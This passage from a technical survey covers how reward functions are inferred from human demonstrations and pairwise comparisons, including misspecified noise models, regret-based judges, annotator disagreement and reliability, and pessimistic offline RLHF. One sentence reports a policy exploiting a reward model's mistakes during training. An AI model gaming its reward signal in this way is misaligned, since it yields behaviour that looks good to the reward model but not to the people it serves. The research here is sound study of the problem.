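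The construction places a spike exactly on the observed data, and Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely to arise in practice. Their encouraging theorem excludes it by requiring strong log-concavity: the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, must curve downwards by at least a constant c in every direction. Then

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) · divergence.

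This divergence is an average over the states the demonstrator visits, under the true reward only. With c = 0.5, a divergence of 0.01 guarantees an expected squared error of at most 0.04, or a typical error of 0.2. The condition roughly means that if raising a reward parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this plausible condition fails.

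They also bound the divergence for particular mistakes. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and the demonstrator uses 0.95, with five actions and rewards of at most 1, the bound is 100, which is too large to be useful. Their experiments are more reassuring. In grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated demonstrators that overestimated their control, planned over too short a horizon or had too little practice. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the divergence. They then trained a policy to imitate ten people playing the landing game. As they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the estimated reward improved steadily. In all these tasks, however, the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad.

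### Which errors preserve the policy

Distance between parameters is a poor guide to whether the learner will act well. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask when a learner with the wrong model still finds a reward equivalent to the true one. Their weaker standard of equivalence requires the same optimal policies, and their stronger one requires the same ranking of all policies. They too study demonstrations, with unlimited data.

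| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Any, if the true demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |
| Always optimal | None | Even a correct model does not determine the ranking |

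The first row is a good reason to assume Boltzmann noise even if that assumption is false. The learner still finds the right policy under almost any pattern of mistakes by the demonstrator, as long as the best actions remain the most common.

None of the usual models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the environment. The three-state example from the previous section shows why. An agent goes from Start to End directly for a reward of 5, or through Middle for a reward of 0 and then 10. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.9 while the true value is 0.95. Demonstrations determine the reward only up to potential shaping, so the learner may infer rewards of 90 for reaching Middle and −90 for the step from Middle to End. With γ = 0.9, the longer route returns 90 − 81 = 9, just as with the original rewards. With γ = 0.95, it returns 90 − 85.5 = 4.5, so the direct route looks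 better, although the longer route's true return is 9.5.

This result need not contradict Hong and colleagues' finding that a small error in the discount factor has a limited effect, because they assume that the data determine a single reward, which rules out arbitrary shaping. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function and require the optimal policies to be exactly the same. In the example, the error of 0.05 does harm only because the potential of Middle is 100. Skalse and Abate expect that nearly correct discount factors usually give similar policies, but leave the proof to later work.

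### From demonstrations to comparisons

The spike in the discouraging theorem depends on continuous actions. A comparison has only two outcomes, so if the assumed probability is close to the true one for every pair, an answer can be a billion times as likely as the assumed model predicts only if it is extremely rare under that model. If the reward range is bounded, we can use the balance condition to prove a counterpart of the encouraging theorem.

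Let r be the true rewards, r̂ the KL projection and D_ab the error in the fitted difference between a and b. Let e_ab be the amount by which the judge's probability departs from the Bradley-Terry probability for r. Multiplying the balance condition for each option by the error in its score and adding up gives

Σ w_ab [σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) − σ(r(a) − r(b))] D_ab = Σ w_ab e_ab D_ab.

Since the slope of σ is at least 1/κ, the left-hand side is at least Σ w_ab D_ab²/κ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most √(Σ w_ab e_ab²) · √(Σ w_ab D_ab²). Therefore

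√(Σ w_ab D_ab²) ≤ κ √(Σ w_ab e_ab²),

or in words, the typical error in the fitted differences is at most κ times the typical error in the probabilities. For the coin-flip judge, the typical error in the probabilities is 0.040 and κ is 57, so the bound is 2.3. The actual error is 0.81. The bound covers only the pairs that the judge compares. Bounding the errors in individual scores also requires a well-connected comparison graph. If rewards may differ by 10, κ is 22,000, and a model would have to be almost perfect for the guarantee to mean anything.

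Less of Skalse and Abate's positive result carries over to comparisons. For demonstrations, every policy that gives each action a positive probability is consistent with Boltzmann noise under some reward. Tables of comparison probabilities usually violate the conditions on cycles and so fit no reward, which leaves the learner with a projection that their theory does not describe. Demonstrations can also show directly that a gamble is better than a certain outcome. If the coin-flip judge had to choose between the 27% gamble and the middle option, the judge would take the gamble 51.8% of the time, and the learner would see that it was better. When the judge compares only outcomes, the learner must calculate the gamble's value, which requires the sizes of the gaps between the outcomes' rewards.

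Skalse and Abate also prove a lemma that applies to any kind of data: the tolerable errors are exactly those that make the judge behave like a correctly modelled judge with a different but equivalent reward. For comparisons of trajectories, such errors include using a wrong constant β and ignoring luck. In the earlier example with two doors, a judge who treats both as worth their average leads the learner to the same ranking of policies, as long as the doors keep opening with equal probability.

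### Doing without the link

The correct order is enough for some purposes. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a fixed policy and returns the one with the highest reward. The formula that Shapira and colleagues derive for its behaviour depends on the reward only through each response's rank among the policy's responses. Any increasing transformation of the reward therefore gives the same result, so scores of 0, 1 and 4 have the same effect as scores of 0, 0.81 and 2.92.

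The order of the rewards is not enough when training with a penalty, because training multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/τ). If the starting policy gives all three options equal probability and τ = 1, a policy trained on the true rewards picks the best option 93.6% of the time, while one trained on the fitted rewards picks it 85.1% of the time. The order is also not enough to choose between gambles or to compare average scores over many prompts.

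A learner who needs only the order can rank options by how often they beat a random opponent, or train a classifier to predict this win rate from the text of a response. Neither method uses a link function, but like counting wins, both fail to recover the sizes of the reward gaps and need all options to face similar opponents. Both would still rank B above the technical answer A in the earlier example.

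The reward gaps can be recovered without knowing the link, provided the same increasing link applies to every pair. Equal win probabilities then imply equal reward gaps. If the judge prefers the best option to some m as often as m to the worst, m's reward is halfway between theirs. Repeating this within each half produces an evenly spaced scale, and comparisons between points on the scale then determine the link. Only the unit remains unknown, because a steeper link with smaller rewards fits equally well.

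This requires a rich set of options. With only the original three, the coin-flip judge's probabilities show only that the lower gap is smaller than the upper one, so the middle option could be worth anything between 0 and 2 on a scale where the best is worth 4. The data therefore cannot determine whether to take the 27% gamble. Wang and colleagues describe an instance of this problem when they warn that an unknown link can make the best policy impossible to determine.

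When rewards are weighted sums of features, different pairs of options can supply the missing information. The probability that a beats b is F(w · x), where x is the difference in features and F is an unknown increasing function. Because F is increasing, all differences x with the same win probability have the same w · x. If the features vary enough, this determines the direction of w but not its length, so the learner can recover the relative importance of the features. Statisticians call this a semiparametric single-index model, because it combines a few parameters in w with an increasing curve F of unspecified shape. It needs more data than a model with a known F, particularly where F is flat. For example, the coin-flip judge prefers an option that is better by 5 in 94.4% of comparisons and one that is better by 6 in 94.8%. The method also cannot correct for a β that varies from pair to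 pair.

A learner can also improve its policy by trial and error without estimating a reward, as in Yue and Joachims's method for retrieval functions. The learner makes a small random change to its policy and keeps it if the new version wins most of many comparisons with the old one. If the new version has a 51% chance of winning each comparison, about 6,800 comparisons are needed for the majority to be right with 95% probability. The search may also stop at a policy that no small change improves, and the learner has no reward function to use in another environment.

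Winning the majority also does not guarantee a higher expected return. In the earlier example, a learner that follows majorities would reject the policy that returns 10 one time in ten, even though it is better and the judge follows the standard model.

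## From 2022: models of how people compare

The misspecified noise in the previous section was mostly invented, such as a coin flip deciding one answer in ten. Since 2022, researchers have proposed more specific models of how people depart from Boltzmann noise on returns. Most add an unknown quantity, such as an annotator's reliability or attention, that comparisons alone usually can't separate from the reward.

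### Judging decisions by regret

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step it takes to reach a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) expect people to prefer the first clip, because people notice whether the actions were good.

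Let V*(s) be the highest expected return from state s, and Q*(s, a) the highest expected return after taking action a there. Knox and colleagues define the regret of a clip as

regret = Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)],

and the probability that the judge prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as σ(regret₂ − regret₁). In this model, regret is the shortfall of the actions in one clip, whereas in earlier sections it was the total loss of a learner. If nothing depends on chance, a clip's regret equals V* of its first state, minus its summed reward, minus V* of its last state. The judge therefore also considers where the clip starts and ends.

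The three-state example from the section on identifiability shows how much the two models can differ. The rewards are 0 from Start to Middle, 10 from Middle to End and 5 from Start to End, with γ = 0.9. The best return is 9 from Start and 10 from Middle, so only the direct step from Start to End has any regret, and its regret is 4.

| Comparison of one-step clips | First wins, summed reward | First wins, regret |
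|---|---|---|
| Start to Middle against Start to End | 0.7% | 98.2% |
| Middle to End against Start to End | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Middle to End against Start to Middle | above 99.9% | 50% |

The models predict the same preferences when two clips start in the same state, end in terminal states and involve no chance. Complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions, so the choice between the models matters mainly for robots and games, where judges usually see short clips.

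Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by a regret-based judge determine the optimal policies. An optimal action has zero regret and every other action has positive regret, so a clip contains only optimal actions exactly when no other clip beats it more than half the time. Every optimal action appears in one of these clips. The proof doesn't use the size of the win probabilities, so it also works for a judge who never makes mistakes.

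Summed rewards do not give the same guarantee if the judge never makes mistakes, as with the parcel deliveries in the first section. Suppose a safe action returns 0, and a risky one returns either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average, but it would be worse if the win were worth 9 instead of 11. An error-free judge of summed rewards would give the same answers in both cases. A judge of regret would prefer both risky outcomes to the safe one if the win were worth 11, and the safe one to both if it were worth 9.

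Noise can solve that problem, but two others remain. First, comparing clips of equal length leaves an additive constant in the reward undetermined. Changing the robot's reward from −1 to +1 per step would fit the same data, but the best policy would then be to avoid the goal forever. Second, comparisons of one-step clips contain no information about the discount factor. If γ were 0.4 in the three-state example, the longer route would return 4 and the direct one would be better. Skalse and colleagues avoid both problems in their positive result for noisy comparisons of fragments by assuming a known discount factor and letting the judge compare fragments of different lengths.

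Regret comparisons can't show how the value of a route is divided among its steps, because potential shaping leaves V* − Q* unchanged. If the judge in the example follows regret but the learner fits summed rewards, the learner infers from one-step clips that the three transitions have rewards of 0, 0 and −4, plus the same unknown constant for each. Without the constant, these are the true rewards after shaping, so they lead to the right policy. If the constant is −5, the longer route returns −9.5 and the direct one −9, so the learner chooses the wrong route.

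Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips from a delivery game. A van on a 10 × 10 grid earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. It also loses 1 or 2 per step depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts, played the game themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

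On held-out answers, the average log loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position. With 18 to 91 answers, the regret model produced a nearly optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model, and with 181 or more both always did. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, it did worse than a policy of random moves.

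The advantage is modest but consistent, and it appears in preferences collected from real people. However, the game involved no chance, so the study does not show whether people ignore luck, as the full regret model assumes. Someone who sees a lottery ticket win may well approve of buying it, even if it was a bad bet. The regret model is also harder to fit, because V* depends on the unknown reward and the learner has to recalculate it for every candidate reward. Knox and colleagues approximated V* using a fixed set of policies.

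### Annotators who want different things

Pooling answers can distort the reward even if every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer recipe A to recipe B by 2. The other 40% have a nut allergy and prefer B, which carries a warning, by 4. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, in *Distributional preference learning* (2024), use the term "hidden context" for information like the allergy, which affects the answers but is missing from the data.

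On average, B is better by 0.4, since 0.6 · 2 − 0.4 · 4 = −0.4. But A wins

0.6 · σ(2) + 0.4 · σ(−4) = 53.6%

of the comparisons, so the fit puts A ahead by 0.14. If the allergic annotators preferred B by 10, the average advantage of B would rise to 2.8, but A would still be ahead by 0.11 in the fit. The allergic annotators already choose B almost every time, so a stronger preference hardly changes their votes. The pooled votes can't even determine which recipe is better on average, because A would also win 53.6% of the time if everyone preferred it by 0.14.

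With more than two options and equally frequent comparisons, the fit ranks options by their average win rate, or Borda count (see the section on dueling bandits). Suppose the judges also compare recipe C, a bland one with a warning. The first group values A, B and C at 2, 0 and −3, and the second at 0, 4 and 2. A beats C 64% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, so the average win rates of A and B become 59% and 69%. B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. This happens to match the order of A and B by average value, but a different third recipe could have kept A first.

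*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) analyses reward fitting as a voting rule that turns the annotators' answers into a ranking. A common requirement for such rules is that a Condorcet winner comes first. The fit violates this requirement in the recipe example, because A beats both B and C but ranks second.

Xiao and colleagues show that the fit meets the requirement when each pair has only one label, which they consider the usual case in practice. The fit also meets it if developers replace several votes on a pair with the majority's choice. Each pair then gives one option a full win and the other nothing. When all pairs are present, an option's total wins equal the number of opponents it defeats, so the fit follows the Copeland rule and ranks A first.

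Whether this is an improvement depends on the goal. Majority labels make the ranking less sensitive to which other options are included, but they discard the size of each majority, and in the example they lead to the recipe that is worse on average. With a single label per pair, the guarantee covers only the winner in the recorded labels. That may not be the option most people prefer, since a randomly chosen annotator would prefer B to A 46% of the time. Xiao and colleagues also propose a fairness criterion for language models, which produce a distribution over responses rather than a single winner. The criterion concerns how well this distribution represents different groups of annotators, and they find that standard RLHF fails it.

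If the data record who gave each answer, the learner can fit a separate reward for each group and recover the differences of 2 and −4. Averaging these differences requires a further assumption, because the learner cannot separate the scale of each group's rewards from its β. The allergic annotators might answer more carefully than the others. If their β were 4, their true preference for B would be only 1, and A would be better on average by 0.8.

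### Annotators of unequal reliability

Some disagreement comes from carelessness and not from taste. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each worker s a separate inverse temperature, so that the worker prefers a to b with probability

σ(βₛ(r(a) − r(b))), with βₛ between −1 and 1.

A worker with a negative β picks the worse option more often than the better one.

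Ignoring these differences compresses large reward gaps, as a single judge's random answers did in the previous section. If half the workers have β = 1 and half answer at random, a learner who pools the answers infers reward differences of 0.47 and 1.05 where the true ones are 1 and 4. The learner still gets the order right if the workers are spread evenly over the pairs. If careless workers handle one kind of pair and careful workers another, β varies between pairs, and the inferred order can also be wrong.

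Even when the learner knows which worker gave each answer, the answers determine the rewards only up to an additive constant and a scale. Shejole and colleagues fix both by requiring the rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Changing the sign of every reward and every β would still fit the answers equally well, but it would reverse the ranking and turn every honest worker into an adversary. To rule this out, the learner needs more information, such as a few workers known to be honest.

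Their algorithm starts with rough estimates and alternates between two steps. To update a worker's β, it adds up the estimated reward differences d between the options the worker chose and those the worker rejected:

βₛ = Σ dᵢ / (2Σ κᵢdᵢ²).

The weight κᵢ is ¼ for a predicted tie and falls as the predicted choice becomes more certain; it is different from the curvature constant. For a worker who answers at random, the positive and negative differences tend to cancel, so β is close to 0. The second step updates the rewards by a weighted least-squares fit in which unreliable workers have little influence.

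Shejole and colleagues prove that each full update increases the likelihood and that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, which need not be the best fit. A further result, on how good each update is, assumes rewards between −0.1 and 0.1 and requires a number of comparisons proportional to the number of workers times the number of items. In their largest real dataset, that product is about 37 million, but the dataset has only 250,249 comparisons, so this result offers little assurance there.

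In that dataset, 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older. The new method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.01% for plain Bradley-Terry. The improvement may be small partly because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions. For judgments of how hard a text is to read, the new method scored 69.6%, plain Bradley-Terry 68.0%, and an older method that also estimates reliability 70.0%. The gains were large only when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data. As the spammers' share rose to 44%, plain Bradley-Terry became much less accurate, while the methods that estimate a β for each worker declined least.

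Age and reading difficulty have reference answers, so a worker who disagrees with them is wrong. Applied to preferences, the same model can make a minority taste look like bad faith. In the recipe example with only A and B, both groups answered honestly, but the model fits the data perfectly if A is better by 4, the first group has β = 0.5 and the allergic group has β = −1. It fits equally well if B is better by 4 and both values of β change sign, which makes the first group look like the one answering in bad faith.

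### Responses that divide opinion

Some responses produce more disagreement than others. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, return to Thurstone's idea of impressions that fluctuate by different amounts. Each response has a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, and the judge prefers a to b with probability

Φ((r(a) − r(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)).

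The plain Bradley-Terry model has no separate term for disagreement, so it shrinks the reward difference. Suppose two responses both have a mean reward of 2, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and judges compare each with a reference response whose mean and standard deviation are both 1. The first wins 76% of the time and the second 67%, so a Bradley-Terry learner estimates their rewards as 1.15 and 0.72 above the reference, although their means are equal. If a response is worse than the reference, disagreement makes it look better than it is.

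Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons do not change if we add a constant to all the means, or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. This ambiguity is hardly worse than that of Boltzmann noise with an unknown β. Sparse data are a more serious problem. With n responses to a prompt, there are n(n − 1)/2 probabilities and 2n − 2 unknowns, even after fixing the zero and the unit, so the judges would have to compare at least four responses. With only two, as in much preference data, a win rate near 50% could result from close means or large disagreement.

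Their remedy is to ask two extra questions about individual responses, namely whether the response clears a low threshold τ₁ and whether it clears a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the two proportions of "yes" answers, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and 84% of judges place a response above the lower one and 50% above the higher one. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so both s and r are 2. If 98% had placed it above the lower threshold, s would be about 1 and r would still be 2. These two anchors determine each response's mean and standard deviation without any comparisons, although comparisons make the estimates more accurate.

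However, the thresholds must mean the same to every judge. This partly brings back the calibration problem that led researchers to prefer comparisons to scores, though judges should find it easier to agree on two thresholds than on a 100-point scale. Fang and colleagues also bound the estimation error, but the bound shrinks slowly with more data when responses have many features. With ten features and functions that are roughly twice differentiable, making the bound ten times smaller takes about ten million times as much data.

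In the experiments, the comparisons came from datasets with several votes per pair, and the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. Reward models trained on the dataset MultiPref had an accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench of 71.7% with plain Bradley-Terry, 73.2% with variances but no anchors, and 80.4% with anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. With HelpSteer3 as the training dataset, the anchored model was better than Bradley-Terry on both benchmarks.

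Fang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry on majority labels, as Xiao and colleagues recommend. The resulting probabilities were often less accurate, and a policy trained on those rewards soon exploited the reward model's mistakes. The anchored rewards remained reliable throughout training, as measured by a separate reward model used as the standard. Penalising responses with high estimated variance also improved the choice among several responses.

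These gains are hard to attribute because a label from a strong reward model contains information about quality, which could improve accuracy even if identification were not a problem. The label also places each response in one of three bands without recording how much people disagree about it. Collecting the anchor labels from people would be a more direct test.

### Differences that judges overlook

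A judge may split evenly between two answers because they are about equally good, or because one contains a serious error that is hard to spot. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates these cases with the formula

log-odds of a over b = η + β(r(a) − r(b)),

where both η and β may differ from pair to pair. The multiplier β measures how much attention the judge gives to the difference, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first answer or the longer one. In Lang and colleagues' work on partial observability, the evaluator could not see the relevant facts, whereas here the facts are in view but take effort to notice.

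The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which a judge maximises the expected value of the choice minus a cost k for each unit of information acquired about the two answers. For a given set of facts, the judge's log-odds are then a default plus the difference in value divided by k, so doubling k halves β. Xing uses this result to motivate the formula and doesn't claim to derive it for every kind of data.

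If attention varies, the fit can rank answers wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair, as with the long technical answer in the previous section. Defaults can be harder to detect. Suppose a short answer is better by 1, with β = 1, but judges have a default of 1.5 in favour of the longer answer. The observed log-odds favour the longer answer by 0.5. If each answer has a fixed bonus for its length or format, the log-odds still sum to zero around every cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, and its scores are β times the true rewards, plus the bonuses.

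Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate the three quantities. For any rewards and any values of β, there are defaults that reproduce the data exactly:

η = observed log-odds − β(r(a) − r(b)).

Even if we rule out defaults, every set of rewards that agrees with the majority on each pair fits the data for some choice of β. A win rate of 55% could come from a reward difference of 0.2 with β = 1 or a difference of 4 with β = 0.05. The judge's mistakes therefore no longer provide information about the size of the reward differences, and the comparisons show at most the order of the rewards. A larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind would not recover the size of the differences.

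When attention is low, even learning the order of two options takes more comparisons. The information in one answer about the reward difference is proportional to β², so if β falls by a factor of ten, learning which option is better takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

Xing looked for effects of this kind in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models. Xing removed ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 32 models, and then separated the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds, against an average of 2.5% in simulations where only sampling noise produced cycles. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), although the evidence was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

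A single score per model describes these votes closely but not exactly, with a loss of only 0.0034 bits per vote. The cycles may instead come from pooling many prompts and many voters with different tastes. A good fit also doesn't rule out large defaults for length or format.

Showing each pair in both orders removes a bias toward the first answer. If the bias adds a constant c to the first answer's log-odds of being chosen, the two orders give log-odds of βΔ + c and βΔ − c for the same answer, where Δ is the reward difference, and their average is βΔ. Swapping the order does not remove a bias toward longer answers, so the learner has to estimate that bias separately, for example by asking judges to compare versions of the same answer with different lengths.

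### Response times

People tend to take longer over close decisions, so response time may indicate how strongly they prefer one option. Xing examined an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true differences were known. Responses averaged 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. A choice alone gave 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time gave 0.035 bits. Some people were also much more sensitive than others, with estimates of β from 0.45 to 2.70. People may behave differently when they compare essays instead of angles.

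Using response times as direct measurements would be risky, because some annotators are simply faster and some texts take longer to read. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore use only the order of the times within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. Let d₁, …, dₖ be the reward differences between the chosen and rejected options, from the fastest answer to the slowest. The method maximises the product of the terms

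e^(dⱼ) / (e^(dⱼ) + … + e^(dₖ) + 1), for j = 1, …, k.

The product is larger when faster answers have larger reward differences. The 1 in the denominator acts as a comparison with a reward difference of zero, so the method also favours reward functions that give the chosen option the higher reward. When the group has only one comparison, the term is σ(d₁), the usual Bradley-Terry probability.

If response speed reliably reflects the size of the difference, it provides cardinal information without relying on the judge's mistakes. Kaufmann and colleagues note that under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of differences determines the rewards up to a constant and a positive scale factor. In their tests with simulated choices and response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry using 61–83% of the data, and randomly shuffled times gave no such benefit. They also report gains for language models,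 using annotator agreement to measure preference strength, and for simulated control tasks, using a measure based on simulated returns. None of these tests used response times from people stating preferences.

Response times may still not separate attention from reward. In the drift-diffusion model, which Kaufmann and colleagues used for some of their simulations, evidence for one option builds up at an average rate v, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. Choices and times together determine v and the threshold. But if v is the product of attention and the reward difference, a judge can produce the same choices and times by seeing a small difference clearly as by barely noticing a large one. A judge who misses an error may also answer quickly, which would count as a strong preference under the method.

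A more direct approach is to vary how much attention judges pay to the same answers. Developers could show judges a pair first under normal conditions and then with more time, or with a tool that points out possible errors. If the win rate moves from 55% to 90%, the judges had overlooked a difference the first time. If it stays at 55% after careful checking, the answers are more likely to be close in value. Xing recommends such interventions, especially for safety-related comparisons, but has not yet tested them.

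## From 2023: learning a reward from a fixed dataset of comparisons

Showing judges the same pair twice, as Xing recommends, requires judges who are still available, but often a developer has only a file of old comparisons and wants the best policy that can be learned from it. A small average error in the estimated rewards does not guarantee a good policy, because the policy may favour responses that rarely appear in the file. In a dueling bandit, the learner would soon show such a response to the judge and find out that it was bad. The learner cannot make this correction with a fixed dataset, so theorists began to study how much lower the chosen policy's expected reward is than that of the best policy.

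### Errors on the pairs in the data

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward of response a to prompt s is w* · φ(s, a), with d known features φ and unknown weights w*. In a language model, the features could be the activations just before the last layer. Let xᵢ be the difference in features between the two responses in comparison i, and let

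Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

If the fitted weights ŵ are wrong by Δ = ŵ − w*, then ΔᵀΣΔ is the squared error in the fitted reward differences, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. When every response has its own weight, Σ is the graph Laplacian.

If the features have length at most L and the weights at most B, reward differences can reach 2LB, so κ = 2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB). Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, maximum likelihood satisfies

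√(ΔᵀΣΔ) ≤ Cκ√((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a constant that they do not specify. (Their lemma has LB in the exponents, but the proof uses 2LB.) The proof follows the one for separate items.

Under this bound, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows as κ². Under the usual large-sample approximation, it grows at most as κ, because each comparison has Fisher information of at least 1/κ. With reward differences of up to 4, the bound therefore overstates the number of comparisons needed by a factor of at least 57, ignoring C.

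### A greedy policy that keeps failing

The bound covers only the kinds of difference that appear in the data. Zhu and colleagues use an example with four responses and two relevant features to show what can go wrong. We can think of the features as an invented reference, with a weight of −1, and a summary, with a weight of 0.1.

| Response | Invented reference | Summary | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
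| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | −1 |
| C | No | No | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 |

The dataset has n − 1 comparisons of A with B, which measure the value of a summary, and one comparison of B with C, which is the only one that contains information about invented references. A Bradley-Terry judge gets the comparison of B with C wrong 27% of the time. When it does, the fit gives invented references a positive weight, and the greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest fitted reward, chooses A or B, whose true reward is at least 1 lower than D's.

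More comparisons of A with B do not correct this. The expected loss stays at about 0.27 however large n becomes (the theorem states a more conservative 0.1). But the average error on the pairs in the dataset falls to zero, because the one badly fitted pair makes up a shrinking share of them. A developer who tested the reward model on held-out pairs from the same source would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

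### Choosing by the worst plausible reward

A pessimistic learner scores each policy by the lowest value it could plausibly have. Let φ(π) be the average features of the responses that policy π chooses, and v the features of some reference point. The learner treats as plausible all weights w with √((w − ŵ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(w − ŵ)) ≤ f, where f is a margin of error from the bound above and λ is a small constant that makes the matrix invertible. The lowest plausible value of π relative to the reference point is then

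Ĵ(π) = ŵ · (φ(π) − v) − f · U(π), with U(π) = √((φ(π) − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ(π) − v)).

U(π) is large when φ(π) − v points in a direction that few comparisons have tested. The learner picks the policy with the highest Ĵ(π).

In the example, let C be the reference point, so its value is exactly 0. If the true weights are among the plausible ones, the lowest plausible values of A and B are at most −0.9 and −1. The learner therefore chooses C or D and loses at most 0.1. With ordinary 95% intervals, D's lower limit typically rises above 0 after about 1,500 comparisons of A with B. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, Zhu and colleagues found that the pessimistic policy's loss shrank as the data grew, while the greedy policy's did not.

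The general guarantee takes only a few steps. Let J(π) be the true value relative to the reference point, π* the best policy and π̂ the pessimistic choice. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The second bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest Ĵ. The third is never positive when the true weights are plausible, because Ĵ is then the minimum over a set that includes them. In the first bracket, the true weights and the most pessimistic ones both lie within f of ŵ, so they can disagree about π* by at most 2f · U(π*). The loss is therefore at most of order

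κ√((d + log(1/δ))/n) · U(π*).

For the pessimistic learner, only the coverage of the best policy matters. For a greedy learner, the third bracket can be positive, and often is, because the learner is more likely to choose a policy whose value the fit overestimates. The derivation also works with any other policy in place of π*, so the pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

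The reference point matters because comparisons give information only about differences. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same in both, so the data cannot determine its weight. Without a reference point, U therefore grows without limit as λ shrinks. With v = (1, 0), U for the first response is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as v.

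They also prove that, once n is large enough, every method has a worst-case loss of at least order Λ√(d/n) over problems with U(π*) at most Λ. This lower bound matches the pessimistic bound except for κ, so it leaves open whether the exponential factor is necessary.

The theory is harder to apply to a neural network that learns its own features. If the reward is not linear in the weights, the error bound contains a term that does not shrink as n grows, and nobody can compute the set of plausible weights exactly. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual KL penalty as a partial substitute, because it keeps the policy near responses like those in the data. But the penalty does not depend on which pairs the judges compared. If the starting policy in the example produced all four responses equally often, the penalty would treat A and D alike.

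Many developers ask labellers to rank K responses and then split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting the pairs gives consistent estimates, but that fitting the full ranking is more efficient in large samples. In their simulations, the advantage was larger for nine responses than for four.

### Why covering every step is not enough

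For comparisons of trajectories, Zhu and colleagues sum the features along each trajectory before taking the difference. If the learner knows the dynamics of the environment, it can compute φ(π) for every policy, and the same guarantee holds. For trajectories of H steps, the exponent in κ becomes 2HLB.

In reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, if the learner sees the reward of every step, it is usually enough for the data to contain the states and actions that a good policy would use. With comparisons, this can be insufficient. Suppose a robot turns left or right twice, and the judges have only compared "left, right" with "right, left". Each turn appears in half of the trajectories at each step, so single steps are covered as well as possible. But the two trajectories have equal returns whether left is worth 1 more than right at both steps or right is worth 1 more than left at both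 steps, so the judges choose between them with equal probability in either case. The best policy is "left, left" in the first case and "right, right" in the second, so in at least one case any learner's return is on average at least 1 below that of the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons.

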